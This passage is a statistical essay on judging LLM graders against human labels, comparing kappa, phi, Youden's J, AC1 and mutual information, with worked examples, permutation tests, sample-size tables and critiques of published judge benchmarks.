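| | Agreement | Excess (points) | Human pass rate after a pass | Human pass rate after a fail | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent labels** | 65% | 0 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
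| **Grader A** | 68% | +3 | 82% | 74% | 0.005 |
| **Grader B** | 88% | +23 | 95% | 34% | 0.29 |
| **Grader C** | 55% | −10 | 73% | 100% | 0.09 |

Grader C agrees with people less often than any other grader in the table, but its verdicts provide about 18 times as much information as Grader A's. Whenever Grader C fails an answer, people passed it. Grader C can therefore be used by reversing its verdicts. This changes observed agreement to 1 − p_o and chance agreement to 1 − p_e, so the excess over chance keeps its size and changes sign. Mutual information stays the same because the reversal only renames the grader's labels.

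Raw agreement doesn't show whether reversing a grader would help. Reversing Grader C lowers its raw agreement from 55 to 45 percent, because the reversed grader passes only 50 answers. Its chance agreement falls further, from 65 to 35 percent, so the reversed grader is 10 points above chance.

A grader is thus least informative, and so least useful, when its excess over chance is zero. In *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) added simulated annotators to two sets of medical data. Each simulated annotator flipped the true label with a fixed probability. The researchers scored every annotator by how hard its labels were to predict from everyone else's. The scores were symmetric around a flip probability of one half, so an annotator who was wrong 90 percent of the time was about as predictable as one who was wrong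 10 percent of the time. They called the completely random annotator the worst case because its labels taught them nothing. Collot and colleagues similarly note that a negative J for an LLM judge indicates systematic misclassification, which flipping the judge's output could correct.

Common verbal scales obscure this. Landis and Koch's 1977 scale labels any kappa below zero "poor" and values from 0 to 0.20 "slight", which makes agreement below chance look like just the next step down. Bland objects that a negative kappa suggests positive disagreement rather than poor agreement. He also warns that only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning, because the lowest possible kappa depends on chance agreement. The size of a negative kappa is hard to interpret, but a clearly negative value should prompt a search for the cause. With an automatic grader, the cause may be a bug, such as a script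 that reads 1 as "harmful" when the grader was using it for "harmless".

Correcting a reversed grader by flipping its labels requires knowing that it is reversed, and the only way to find out is to compare its labels with trusted ones. In simulations by Subramanian and colleagues, where the model had no true labels to learn from, its accuracy fell considerably only when a large proportion of the simulated annotators consistently flipped the correct label. If most raters are reversed and no true labels are available, the accurate minority appears to be the reversed group.

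A verdict that is independent of the human label when taken alone can still be informative when combined with other facts about the item. Suppose a test set has 100 maths answers and 100 essays, and people pass half of each. A grader agrees with people on every maths answer and contradicts them on every essay. Its overall agreement is 50 percent, the chance level, and its verdict alone gives no information about the human label. But anyone who also knows the subject can work out the label every time, by keeping the verdict for maths and reversing it for essays. Benish notes the general point that two tests together can provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone. It is therefore worth breaking agreement down by type of item before discarding a grader at chance.

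### Where the result fails

With three or more labels, independent labels still agree at the chance level, but now dependent labels can too. Suppose people use three labels equally often, and a grader always gets the first label right and always swaps the other two. It agrees with people on one third of the items, and chance agreement is also one third, so its excess is zero. Yet its labels completely determine the human ones, so the mutual information is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three equally common labels.

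This happens because excess agreement is the sum of one covariance per label. Each covariance is the share of items to which both raters give that label, minus the share expected by chance. In this example the first label contributes 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9 and the other two contribute 0 − 1/9 = −1/9 each, so the total is zero. With only two labels, the covariances are always equal, so they cannot cancel.

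Checking agreement separately for each label can also miss a connection between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. With three labels, a grader could give the right one a third of the time and otherwise always give the next one in a fixed cycle. Agreement on each label would then be exactly at the chance level, but every verdict would rule out one of the three possible human labels. Only the full table of verdicts against human labels, or a measure that uses all of it, such as mutual information, would show the connection.

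A perfect swap is unlikely in practice, but a grader could plausibly score consistently too low or too high. Suppose people use the scores 1 to 5 equally often, and a strict grader gives every answer one point less than people do, except that a 1 stays a 1. The two match only on the 1s, or 20 percent of the answers, which is also the chance level. The grader still provides 1.92 of the 2.32 bits needed to know the human score, because the only human scores it fails to distinguish are 1 and 2. The difference between the average scores would reveal the shift.

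The exception matters even for graders that seem to give only yes/no labels. A grader that can also answer "cannot assess" has three labels, so the proof for two labels does not cover it.

### A judge close to chance

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found an LLM judge whose agreement with other judges was barely above chance. Seven judges scored plans by AI agents that carry out requests by calling software tools. They gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: tool choice, parameter names, call order and coverage of the request. Six judges were general-purpose models, and the seventh was Prometheus-2, an open-weight model from 2024 trained specifically for grading.

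When the judges could see a correct plan, pairs of general-purpose judges gave the same score in 70 to 89 percent of cases, with kappa between 0.23 and 0.61. Prometheus-2 matched the other judges in only 42 to 52 percent of cases, with or without a correct plan, and its kappa was between 0.01 and 0.07. With a correct plan, its agreement with the other judges was about 0.5 to 4 percentage points above chance.

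Low agreement between two graders means that they cannot both be very good, but it does not show which one is at fault. If their scores are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with any third set of scores add up to at most 1, so at most one of the correlations can exceed 0.71. Deciding between the graders requires comparing their scores with reference labels.

The reference in AgentJudgeBench is a program that compares each plan with the correct one. Verma and colleagues measure a judge's alignment with it as one minus the absolute difference between the two scores, averaged over the criteria. Prometheus-2's alignment was between 57 and 69 percent, depending on the difficulty of the request, the model that wrote the plan and whether the judge saw a correct plan. The other judges ranged from 69 to 97 percent. This suggests that most of the disagreement came from Prometheus-2, at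 least on this task.

The judge's weakness was concentrated in two of the four criteria. When it was shown a correct plan, its alignment was 44 percent on parameter names, compared with 87 to 90 percent for the other judges, and 56 percent on coverage, compared with 93 to 94 percent. It was within the range of the other judges on the choice of tools and the order of calls. The reference program's flaws are too small to explain these gaps. A human annotator who checked the program's scores on 120 hard plans accepted 82.5 percent of them for parameter names and 98.3 percent for coverage.

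An alignment of 57 to 69 percent is above the 50 percent that Verma and colleagues give as the expected result for an independent judge. That baseline holds for a judge that uses the three scores equally often on plans that deserve a 0 or a 1. A judge that always gives a 1 is also independent of the plans, but its alignment equals their average reference score, which ranged from 65.5 to 96.1 percent. Prometheus-2's alignment was 5 to 30 points lower than this constant judge's in all 30 combinations of model, difficulty and access to a correct plan.

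The general-purpose judges do poorly in the same comparison. On hard requests, without a correct plan for reference, they scored plans by the model Llama-3.3-70B with an alignment of 83.3 to 84.6 percent. A judge that always gave a 1 would have reached about 84.5. The prompt had told them to give a 1 unless they saw a clear violation, and without a correct plan they seem to have given a 1 most of the time. Verma and colleagues attribute the similar results mainly to the difficulty of the task, since changing the default score to 0.5 raised alignment by at most one point on plans by the three strongest plan-writing models, though it raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest.

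Prometheus-2's scores may still be informative. Grader C also falls far short of a constant grader, yet its verdicts are useful. With three possible scores, a consistent shift could also have lowered exact agreement without destroying the information. Such a shift is plausible because Prometheus-2's grades, which run from 1 to 5, had to be fitted to the three-level scale of the other judges. Verma and colleagues have released every judge's verdicts, so anyone can check for a shift by tabulating Prometheus-2's scores against the reference.

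## Reading raw agreement beside chance-corrected statistics

Excess agreement is hard to compare between test sets because its maximum depends on the human labels. A perfect grader passes the same share of answers as people do, so its excess is 2h(1 − h). That is 50 percentage points when people pass half the answers, 32 for the 200 answers used so far, and 9.5 when people pass 95 percent. Three common statistics for yes/no labels divide the excess so that chance agreement scores 0 and a perfect grader scores 1. They differ only in the divisor.

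| Statistic | Excess agreement divided by | Divisor here | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Youden's J** | 2h(1 − h) | 0.320 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 1 − p_e = h(1 − g) + g(1 − h) | 0.350 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| **Phi** | 2√[h(1 − h) g(1 − g)] | 0.346 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Youden's J divides a grader's excess agreement by the excess agreement of a perfect grader. Grader A has 3 of the possible 32 points and Grader B has 23. The divisor depends only on the human pass rate, so on a single test set J ranks graders in the same order as excess agreement does.

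Cohen's kappa is easiest to read as the percentage by which a grader's disagreements with people fall below the number expected by chance. A grader that passed 150 of the 200 answers independently of people's verdicts would disagree with them on 70. Grader A disagrees on 64, or 9 percent fewer, and Grader B on 24, or 66 percent fewer.

Phi divides the difference between observed and chance agreement by twice the product of the two labels' standard deviations, so it is the ordinary correlation between the labels. Its square multiplied by the number of items is the chi-squared statistic, a standard test of independence. This statistic is 1.5 for Grader A and 88 for Grader B, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level.

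Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, show that kappa and phi are different averages of the same two numbers, which for a grader are the percentage reductions in false negatives and in false positives compared with independent labels. On the 200 answers, independent labels would give 40 false negatives and 30 false positives. Grader B has 17 and 7, so the reductions are 57.5 and 77 percent. Phi is the geometric mean of the two reductions, and kappa is their harmonic mean, which is never larger.

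If both raters pass the same share of the answers, the three divisors are equal and so are the statistics. Otherwise the grader's pass rate matters. With h = 0.8, kappa's divisor falls from 0.8 for a grader that passes nothing to 0.2 for one that passes everything. Of two graders with the same positive excess, the one that passes more answers therefore has the higher kappa. In general, at a given positive excess, kappa is higher for a grader that less often gives the label that is rarer among the human labels. Phi's divisor is largest when the grader passes half the answers, so at a given positive excess phi is higher the further the grader's pass rate is from half, in either direction.

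Delgado and Tibau reject kappa for comparing classifiers because it can rise as a classifier gets worse. For a grader with one true positive, one true negative and five false positives, increasing the false negatives from five to 50 raises kappa from −0.67 to −0.19, while phi falls from −0.67 to −0.81. But kappa is negative in all their two-label examples of this. When a grader is better than chance, an extra error of either kind lowers both of the reductions that kappa averages, so it always lowers kappa too. The anomaly therefore matters little when choosing between two graders that are both better than chance.

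### Five correlations with one value

Rao and Callison-Burch show that for yes/no labels, Pearson's r, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are always equal. Papers sometimes report several of these correlations between a grader's labels and people's as if they were separate evidence, but they are the same number. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. Two labels produce only two ranks, and replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order does not change a correlation, so rho equals r. Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of items. A pair counts in favour of the grader if it joins a true positive with a true negative, and against it if it joins a false positive with a false negative, which gives the same numerator as phi. The equality no longer holds with three or more labels, counting "cannot assess" as a label.

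Kappa does add something to phi. The ratio of the two is 1 if the raters have equal label rates and less than 1 if they differ, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reading the gap as a measure of how far the grader's rate has drifted from the human one. The gap is not very sensitive, however. The ratio depends only on how many times larger one rater's odds of a pass are than the other's. If that factor is r, then

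kappa / phi = 2√r / (1 + r)

Even when one rater's odds of giving the positive label are double the other's, kappa is only 6 percent below phi, and that gap doesn't show which rater is more lenient. Reporting how often each rater gives the positive label shows both the size and the direction of the difference between them.

### Statistics with a different chance level

Scott's pi has the same form as kappa but uses Scott's chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha nearly equals pi when each item has one grader label and one human label. In this case alpha exceeds pi by (1 − pi) / 2n, where n is the number of items, which follows from an identity that Rao and Callison-Burch give for any number of raters. With 200 answers, the difference is about 0.002 for Grader A and 0.001 for Grader B. Alpha is useful for panels of raters, missing labels and ordered scores, but for one grader and one set of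 yes/no human labels it gives no information beyond pi.

The prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at one half, which turns the kappa formula into 2p_o − 1, so it is raw agreement on a different scale. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes that PABAK assumes equally common labels and depends only on observed agreement.

Gwet's AC1 also uses kappa's formula, but with Gwet's chance level, which falls as the labels become more lopsided. The table gives all these statistics for the 200 answers.

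| | Raw agreement | Kappa | Scott's pi | Adjusted kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent labels** | 65% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| **Grader A** | 68% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| **Grader B** | 88% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| **Grader C** | 55% | −0.29 | −0.29 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| **Always pass** | 80% | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Grader A's AC1 of 0.51 is almost entirely due to the lower chance level, since independent labels have an AC1 of 0.46. The grader that passes everything has an AC1 of 0.76, well above Grader A's. Even Grader C, which agrees with people as rarely as its pass rate allows, has a positive value. Zero on these two scales therefore does not mean that the labels are independent. The adjusted kappa is zero when matches and mismatches are equally common. The formula in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) gives an AC1 of zero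 when a² + d² = (b + c)² / 2, where a and d are the counts of matches and b and c are the counts of mismatches. Independence instead requires ad = bc.

AC1 has become popular because kappa can be low even when raters nearly always match, if one label is very common. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement statistics in language research, notes that recent studies with very uneven labels report AC1 beside kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reviews the dispute, citing 2022 simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and a 2023 objection by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and so measures something else. Both points can be true, but a steadier estimate doesn't help someone validate a grader if a grader that ignores the answers can score 0.76.

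### Raw and corrected figures in published comparisons

Correcting for chance can greatly change how reliable an LLM judge appears. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such judges, had eleven language models and two string-matching rules mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. The task was easy for people, who individually matched the majority human label on 98.5 percent of a sample, with a Scott's pi of 0.96. Nearly all the judges also had high raw agreement with people, but fewer had a high pi. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on well over 80 percent of the answers but had a pi of only 0.59.

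Part of this wider spread comes from dividing by chance disagreement, which stretches both the differences between judges and the sampling error. A rule that required an exact match with a reference answer was 26 points below people on raw agreement and 64 points below on pi. Two other results are better evidence for pi. First, it changed the order of the judges. Gemma 2B agreed with people more often than the exact-match rule did but had the lowest pi of all. Second, pi was a better guide to how close a judge's scores were to human scores. Judges with a pi above 0.80 scored each model within about 5 points of the human score, while some with more than 90 percent raw agreement were over 10 points off.

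Thakur and colleagues had used kappa in an earlier version of the paper. They switched because Cohen's chance level adjusts for the difference between the raters' label rates, which was part of what they wanted to measure. (The formula they print for pi in their appendix on metrics is actually Cohen's, so it is unclear which one they calculated, but the two rarely differ much.)

Graders did not need a high pi to rank models well. A rule that looked for a reference answer anywhere in the response had a pi of 0.64, and the judge Mistral 7B had 0.66. Both ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. A judge that is too strict with every model to a similar degree can still rank them correctly, even though its scores are wrong.

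Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only when they are calculated on the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench, a gap they call "kappa deflation". Their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, but the kappas seem to include them. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. If chance agreement with ties is about 35 percent, as it was for GPT-4 and the experts on this benchmark, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 68 percent. The gap on the same items would then be 17 points instead of 34, and the other 17 would come from dropping the ties. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, whereas Norman and colleagues explain the large gap by saying that balanced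 labels raise it.

### Two judges that J and kappa rank differently

Collot and colleagues argue for choosing a judge by J instead of kappa or similar statistics. They recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1) / 2 and ranks judges in the same order. One of their examples compares two judges on the same 1,000 replies, of which 83 violate a safety policy.

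| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations caught, of 83** | 63 | 47 |
| **False alarms, of 917** | 133 | 69 |
| **Raw agreement** | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| **Chance agreement** | 75.4% | 82.0% |
| **Youden's J** | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| **Phi** | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| **AC1** | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Judge 1 has the higher J, Judge 2 has the higher kappa and AC1, and their phi values are nearly equal. But a judge that never reported a violation would have an AC1 of 0.91, higher than either judge's.

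Judge 1 catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed violation is relative to a false alarm, and each statistic has its own weighting built in. Raw agreement counts the two errors equally. J counts a missed violation as about 11 false alarms, because the test set has 11 times as many harmless replies as violations. Kappa's weight depends on the quality of the judge. It is also about 11 near chance, but falls to about 3 at a kappa of 0.4 and towards 1 for a nearly perfect judge. Four false alarms for each extra violation is therefore a good trade under J but a bad one under kappa at the 0.4 level. A team that knows how bad a missed violation is in its own setting should use its own weighting.

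Collot and colleagues choose J because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. If a model's true violation rate is x, a judge reports a rate of

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The difference between two models' reported rates is J times the difference between their true rates. A true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 6.1 points with Judge 1 and 4.9 with Judge 2.

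Collot and colleagues have two objections to kappa, pi and alpha. The first is that these statistics change with the share of violations in the test set, whereas Youden's J stays the same as long as sensitivity and specificity do. The second is that these statistics measure how consistently two annotators label. Collot and colleagues consider a correction for chance irrelevant when the truth is known and the question is how accurate a judge is.

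The objection about the share of violations is sound, and it is a good reason not to compare kappas from different test sets. The claim that chance is irrelevant is weaker. J is zero for a judge that guesses, and its numerator is excess agreement, so it corrects for chance as much as kappa does. Kappa also has a meaning when one rater is the truth. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) points out that it then equals chance-corrected accuracy, which weather forecasters call the Heidke skill score. And the human labels in a validation study may themselves be wrong.

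J also has a problem on its own terms, because a larger reported difference between two models is not always easier to detect. The reported rates have sampling error, which increases as the judge flags more replies, up to half of them. Dividing J by the standard deviation of the judge's labels gives a quantity proportional to phi, so for models whose violation rates are close to each other and to the test set's, the number of replies needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to phi squared. Judges 1 and 2 are practically tied by that standard.

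In another example from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 replies are violations. Judge 3 catches 50 of them with 20 false alarms, and Judge 4 catches 40 with none. Collot and colleagues consider Judge 3 the right choice because its J is higher (0.225 versus 0.20). But its phi is lower (0.35 versus 0.41), so it would need about a third more replies per model to detect the same small difference between models. When there are very many replies per model, sampling error matters less, and the main danger is that a judge's error rates differ from one model to another. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes these rates are the same for every model.

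They also ran a simulation with 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models, with true violation rates between 1 and 50 percent, and three judges, whose rates of catching violations and raising false alarms were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Balanced accuracy on a separate labelled set picked that judge in 75.2 percent of scenarios, against 70.7 percent for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels), 67.5 percent for raw accuracy and 61.7 percent for F1. The main text gives 800 labelled examples and 200 replies per model, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each. When judges were chosen by raw accuracy, ranking errors more than doubled if violations were very rare in the labelled set rather than balanced.

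The simulation is good evidence against choosing judges by raw accuracy, but it did not include kappa or phi. Its judges are also unusual because half of them, on average, have a higher false-alarm rate than detection rate, so they tend to rank models backwards. Such a judge can still have high raw accuracy if it flags almost nothing and violations are rare. J is negative for this judge, but so are kappa and phi, which always have the same sign as J. Kappa may therefore share some of the advantage that balanced accuracy has in this simulation.

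### Verbal scales

Many papers describe kappa values in words using Landis and Koch's scale. It calls values below zero "poor", values from 0 to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". In November 2026, *Whose Safety?* still called it the usual scale. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended the scale as a useful guideline.

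Other papers have changed the labels. *An Interpretable Hybrid SFNet Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Site Bone Fracture Detection* calls every kappa below 0.40 "poor", including the values that Landis and Koch call "fair". The paper on security comments keeps the numerical bands but renames the lowest two "unusable" and "limited". *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes ten kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 as "moderate" to "strong". None of these labels depends on what the grader is used for. A kappa of 0.6 could be enough for a grader that sorts replies for human review but far too low for one that decides alone whether a model is safe to release.

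The bands are also narrow compared with the sampling error in a typical validation set. With 200 answers, the 95 percent interval for Grader B's kappa runs from about 0.53 to 0.78, so its agreement could be "moderate" or "substantial". Grader A's interval runs from −0.06 to 0.23 and spans three bands.

Applying these labels to AC1 is worse. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the scale is inappropriate for AC1. On the 200 answers, a grader that passes everything would have "substantial" agreement by this scale. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events and objects in videos, applies the scale to AC1 anyway. A second annotator checked quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". For surgery videos, the two annotators agreed on 83 percent of decisions and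 AC1 was 0.78, which the paper counts as substantial. With two labels, Gwet's chance level is one minus Scott's, so Scott's pi can be estimated from these figures. Allowing for rounding, it is between about 0.1 and 0.3, which is "slight" to "fair" on the same scale. The decisions may still be good, but the annotators rarely agreed on which ones were not "acceptable".

Agreement between people on the same task is a better yardstick because it takes the difficulty of the task into account. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judge's kappa with the ten kappas between pairs of its five human annotators, and gives a confidence interval for the judge. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because the judge is compared with the combined label of several people, which is usually less noisy than one person's. A fairer test would compare each person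 with the combined label of the others. If people hardly agree with each other, matching their level of agreement is only weak evidence that the judge is good.

### Figures to report together

No single statistic is enough to assess a grader, but a short list is. The middle column gives the values for Grader A.

| Figure | Grader A | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **The four counts** | 123, 37, 27 and 13 | Readers can calculate every other statistic for yes/no labels |
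| **Label rates** | People pass 80%, grader 75% | Whether the grader is stricter or more lenient than people |
| **Raw and chance agreement** | 68% and 65% | How far the grader is above what its label rates produce by chance |
| **Agreement of the best constant grader** | 80% | Whether the grader makes fewer errors than one verdict for everything |
| **Kappa or phi, with an interval** | Kappa 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.23) | The excess on a common scale, and whether it could be zero |
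| **Sensitivity and specificity** | 77% and 32.5% | Which errors the grader makes, so that readers can apply their own costs |
| **Agreement between people** | Needs a second human label | How much agreement the task allows |
| **Items left out** | None | Whether ties, refusals or "cannot assess" verdicts changed the result |

J follows from sensitivity and specificity, so it needs no separate line. Pi and alpha would add almost nothing for Grader A, and the adjusted kappa only repeats raw agreement. If all the human labels are the same, phi is undefined and kappa is uninformative. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend giving the counts in such cases and marking the coefficient as not available, instead of dropping the criterion or entering a zero.

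Rubrics with several criteria need these figures for each criterion. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, a grader has a kappa of 0.9 on an easy criterion that 80 percent of items meet and 0.2 on a hard one that 5 percent meet. The average is 0.55, but they estimate that pooling all the decisions would give about 0.85, which hides the low kappa on the hard criterion. One misreading of an answer can also cause errors on several criteria, so they recommend resampling whole items when estimating the confidence interval, because treating each decision as independent would make it too narrow.

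## Telling a weak grader from a weak test set

A grader can score close to chance because it cannot tell good answers from bad ones, because the test set is too small, or because people gave nearly every item the same label. Kappa may be the same in all three cases, so someone who looks only at kappa could discard a good grader or collect thousands of extra labels for a bad one.

### The chance band

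Labels that are independent of people's verdicts rarely match them at exactly the chance level in a given sample. If a grader's 150 passes fall at random among the 200 answers used so far, an average of 120 will land on the 160 answers that people passed, but one arrangement might give 117 and another 124. With both label counts fixed, the number of true positives follows the hypergeometric distribution (the one for draws without replacement), and its standard deviation here is about 2.5. Each extra true positive brings an extra true negative, so the number of matches varies twice as much, and agreement over N items has a standard deviation of

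2 √[ h(1 − h) g(1 − g) / (N − 1) ]

For the 200 answers, this gives the 2.5 percentage points mentioned earlier. About 95 percent of random arrangements fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the chance level, so the chance band is 60 to 70 percent. Grader A's 68 percent lies inside this band, while Grader B's 88 percent is more than nine standard deviations above chance.

The band relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when independent labels would put fewer than about five items in one of the four cells. A permutation test avoids the approximation:

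1. Calculate the grader's agreement with people.
2. Leave the human labels in place and shuffle the grader's labels at random among the items. Both raters keep their label rates, but any connection between the two sets of labels disappears.
3. Calculate agreement again.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the calculation 10,000 times.
5. Find the share of arrangements, counting the original as one of them, whose agreement is at least as far from the chance level as the grader's. This share is the p-value.

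About 15 percent of shuffles reach Grader A's agreement, and about as many fall equally far below chance, so its p-value is about 0.3. Both directions count because a grader well below chance is also informative. For yes/no labels, Fisher's exact test gives the same kind of answer without shuffling, but the permutation test also works for ordered scores with partial credit. With three or more labels, mutual information is better than agreement in steps 1, 3 and 5, because the two sets of labels can be dependent and still agree at exactly the chance level.

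### How many items a test needs

For an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level, the true excess over chance must be about 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for the number of items gives

N ≈ 7.85 × 4h(1 − h)g(1 − g) / excess² = 7.85 / phi²

| Phi | Items needed |
|---|---|
| **0.05** | 3,140 |
| **0.087 (Grader A)** | 1,050 |
| **0.2** | 200 |
| **0.3** | 90 |
| **0.5** | 30 |

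A small test set can confirm that a good grader beats chance, but confirming it for a grader like A would take about five times as many items as the test set had. With 200 answers, a grader whose true agreement was 3 points above chance would still score inside the chance band about 77 percent of the time. A non-significant result is therefore expected from such a grader and does not prove it useless.

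A confidence interval is more helpful than the test here. The 95 percent interval for Grader A's excess is about −2 to +8 points, and a perfect grader's excess would be 32. The 200 answers are too few to show whether Grader A is slightly useful or not useful at all, but they are enough to show that it isn't good. A team that needs a Youden's J of at least 0.5, which here means an excess of at least 16 points, can reject it without collecting more labels. If the same percentages had come from 20 answers, the interval would have been about −13 to +19 points, and rejecting the grader would have been premature.

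### Items that belong together

The chance band and the simple shuffle both assume that items are independent. Many test sets break this assumption, for example by including ten answers to each of 20 prompts. In an extreme case, each rater gives all ten answers to a prompt the same verdict because the prompt is either easy or hard. If people pass every answer on 16 prompts and the grader passes every answer on 15, the label rates are the same as before, but there are only 20 independent items, and the standard deviation of agreement is 7.9 points instead of 2.5. Shuffling the 200 labels one by one would still give 2.5 points, which could make a lucky grader look significantly better than chance.

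Usually the verdicts on answers to one prompt are correlated without being identical. If ρ_h and ρ_g are the correlations between two verdicts on the same prompt, for people and for the grader, and each prompt has m answers, the variance of chance agreement grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) ρ_h ρ_g

With ten answers per prompt and both correlations at 0.5, the factor is 3.25, so 200 answers provide about as much evidence as 62 independent ones. If only one rater's verdicts cluster by prompt, the factor is 1 and the simple shuffle is still valid.

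The remedy is to shuffle the verdicts by whole prompt, so that the grader's ten verdicts on one prompt move together to another. If prompts have different numbers of answers, verdicts should move only between prompts with the same number. Shuffling within each prompt instead tests whether the grader can tell good answers from bad ones to the same prompt. A grader that only recognises hard prompts would pass the whole-prompt test but fail the within-prompt one.

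Rubrics need the same care, also because shuffling verdicts across criteria can understate chance agreement. Suppose people mark one criterion "met" for 90 percent of answers and another for 10 percent, and a grader has the same rates but ignores the answers. It agrees with people on 82 percent of the verdicts for each criterion. Pooled over both criteria, each rater says "met" half the time, so shuffling all the verdicts together would put chance agreement at 50 percent and make the grader look excellent. Moving an answer's whole set of verdicts to another answer avoids this, because verdicts are still compared only within the same criterion.

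Confidence intervals require the same grouping. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments and compared the results with the work of two tax-law experts. To calculate intervals, they resampled whole judgments 10,000 times, keeping each judgment's issues and citations together, because items from the same judgment depend on one another and because they had drawn the sample by judgment. The model found 28 of the 47 issues that one expert listed for 20 judgments, or 60 percent, with an interval of 42 to 85 percent. Treating the 47 issues as independent would have given an interval of about 46 to 74 percent, only two thirds as wide.

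### High agreement with a low kappa

A large sample of independent items can still be a weak test set if people give nearly all of them the same label. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, described two paradoxes of kappa. One is that two raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa when one label is very common. (The other concerns unequal label rates, which can raise kappa at a given level of agreement.)

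Grader B illustrates the first paradox. In the table, the grader's sensitivity stays at 89 percent and its specificity at 82.5 percent, while only the share of answers that people pass changes.

| Human pass rate | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Grader's fails that people also fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 86% | 50% | 0.72 | 89% |
| **80%** | 88% | 65% | 0.66 | 66% |
| **95%** | 89% | 82% | 0.38 | 29% |
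| **99%** | 89% | 88% | 0.12 | 7% |

Raw agreement hardly changes, while kappa falls from 0.72 to 0.12. The grader wrongly fails about 11 percent of good answers in every row. When 99 percent of answers are good, it wrongly fails about 13 good answers for every bad one it catches.

The low kappa correctly describes how the verdicts perform on that set of answers, where a fail from the grader is usually wrong. But it is a poor measure of the grader's ability, which is the same in every row. Someone who sees a kappa of 0.12 on a test set where one label is rare cannot tell from that number whether the grader is weak. Sensitivity and specificity would show whether it is, but estimating both requires enough items with the rare label.

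### A comparison that no judge could have passed

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) had very few items with the rare label, "pass". The system rewrites prompts until a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gives a bad response, and three LLM judges vote on whether each response fails. The agreement figures compare the judges with one another, not with people. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B agreed on 86.7 percent of responses, against 87.3 percent expected by chance, for a kappa of −0.053. Llama 3.3 70B voted "pass" once and GPT-OSS 120B did so three times.

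The paper reports 45 items, but its figures fit 30, the size of the pilot study. It lists one and three passes as 3 and 10 percent, which is right for 30 items, but they would be 2 and 7 percent of 45. Similarly, four disagreements give 86.7 percent agreement among 30 items but would give 91.1 percent among 45.

One judge gave one pass vote and the other gave three, so the single pass could either match one of the three or match none. A match would have given 93.3 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.47. There was no match, which would also happen 90 percent of the time with random votes. Because a match would have happened by chance 10 percent of the time, no result with these vote counts could have shown better-than-chance agreement at the 5 percent significance level.

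The third judge, Qwen3 32B, also voted "pass" three times, and all seven pass votes fell on different responses. If the judges had placed these votes at random among 30 responses, there would have been a 58 percent chance of no overlap, so the failure to agree is less serious than it looks.

Khandelwal rightly recommends treating a kappa near zero in such data as a sign of lopsided labels, not as proof that the judges are independent. The paper also recommends reporting how often the panel split in each category of task. The panel never split on reasoning, but it split 13 percent of the time on tool use and 33 percent of the time on following instructions. These rates suggest where to look for more borderline responses. But they are no better than kappa at showing whether the judges are reliable, because judges that fail everything never disagree. All the reasoning votes were "fail", so they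 provide no evidence that the judges would recognise a correct answer.

### Two experts and a handful of low scores

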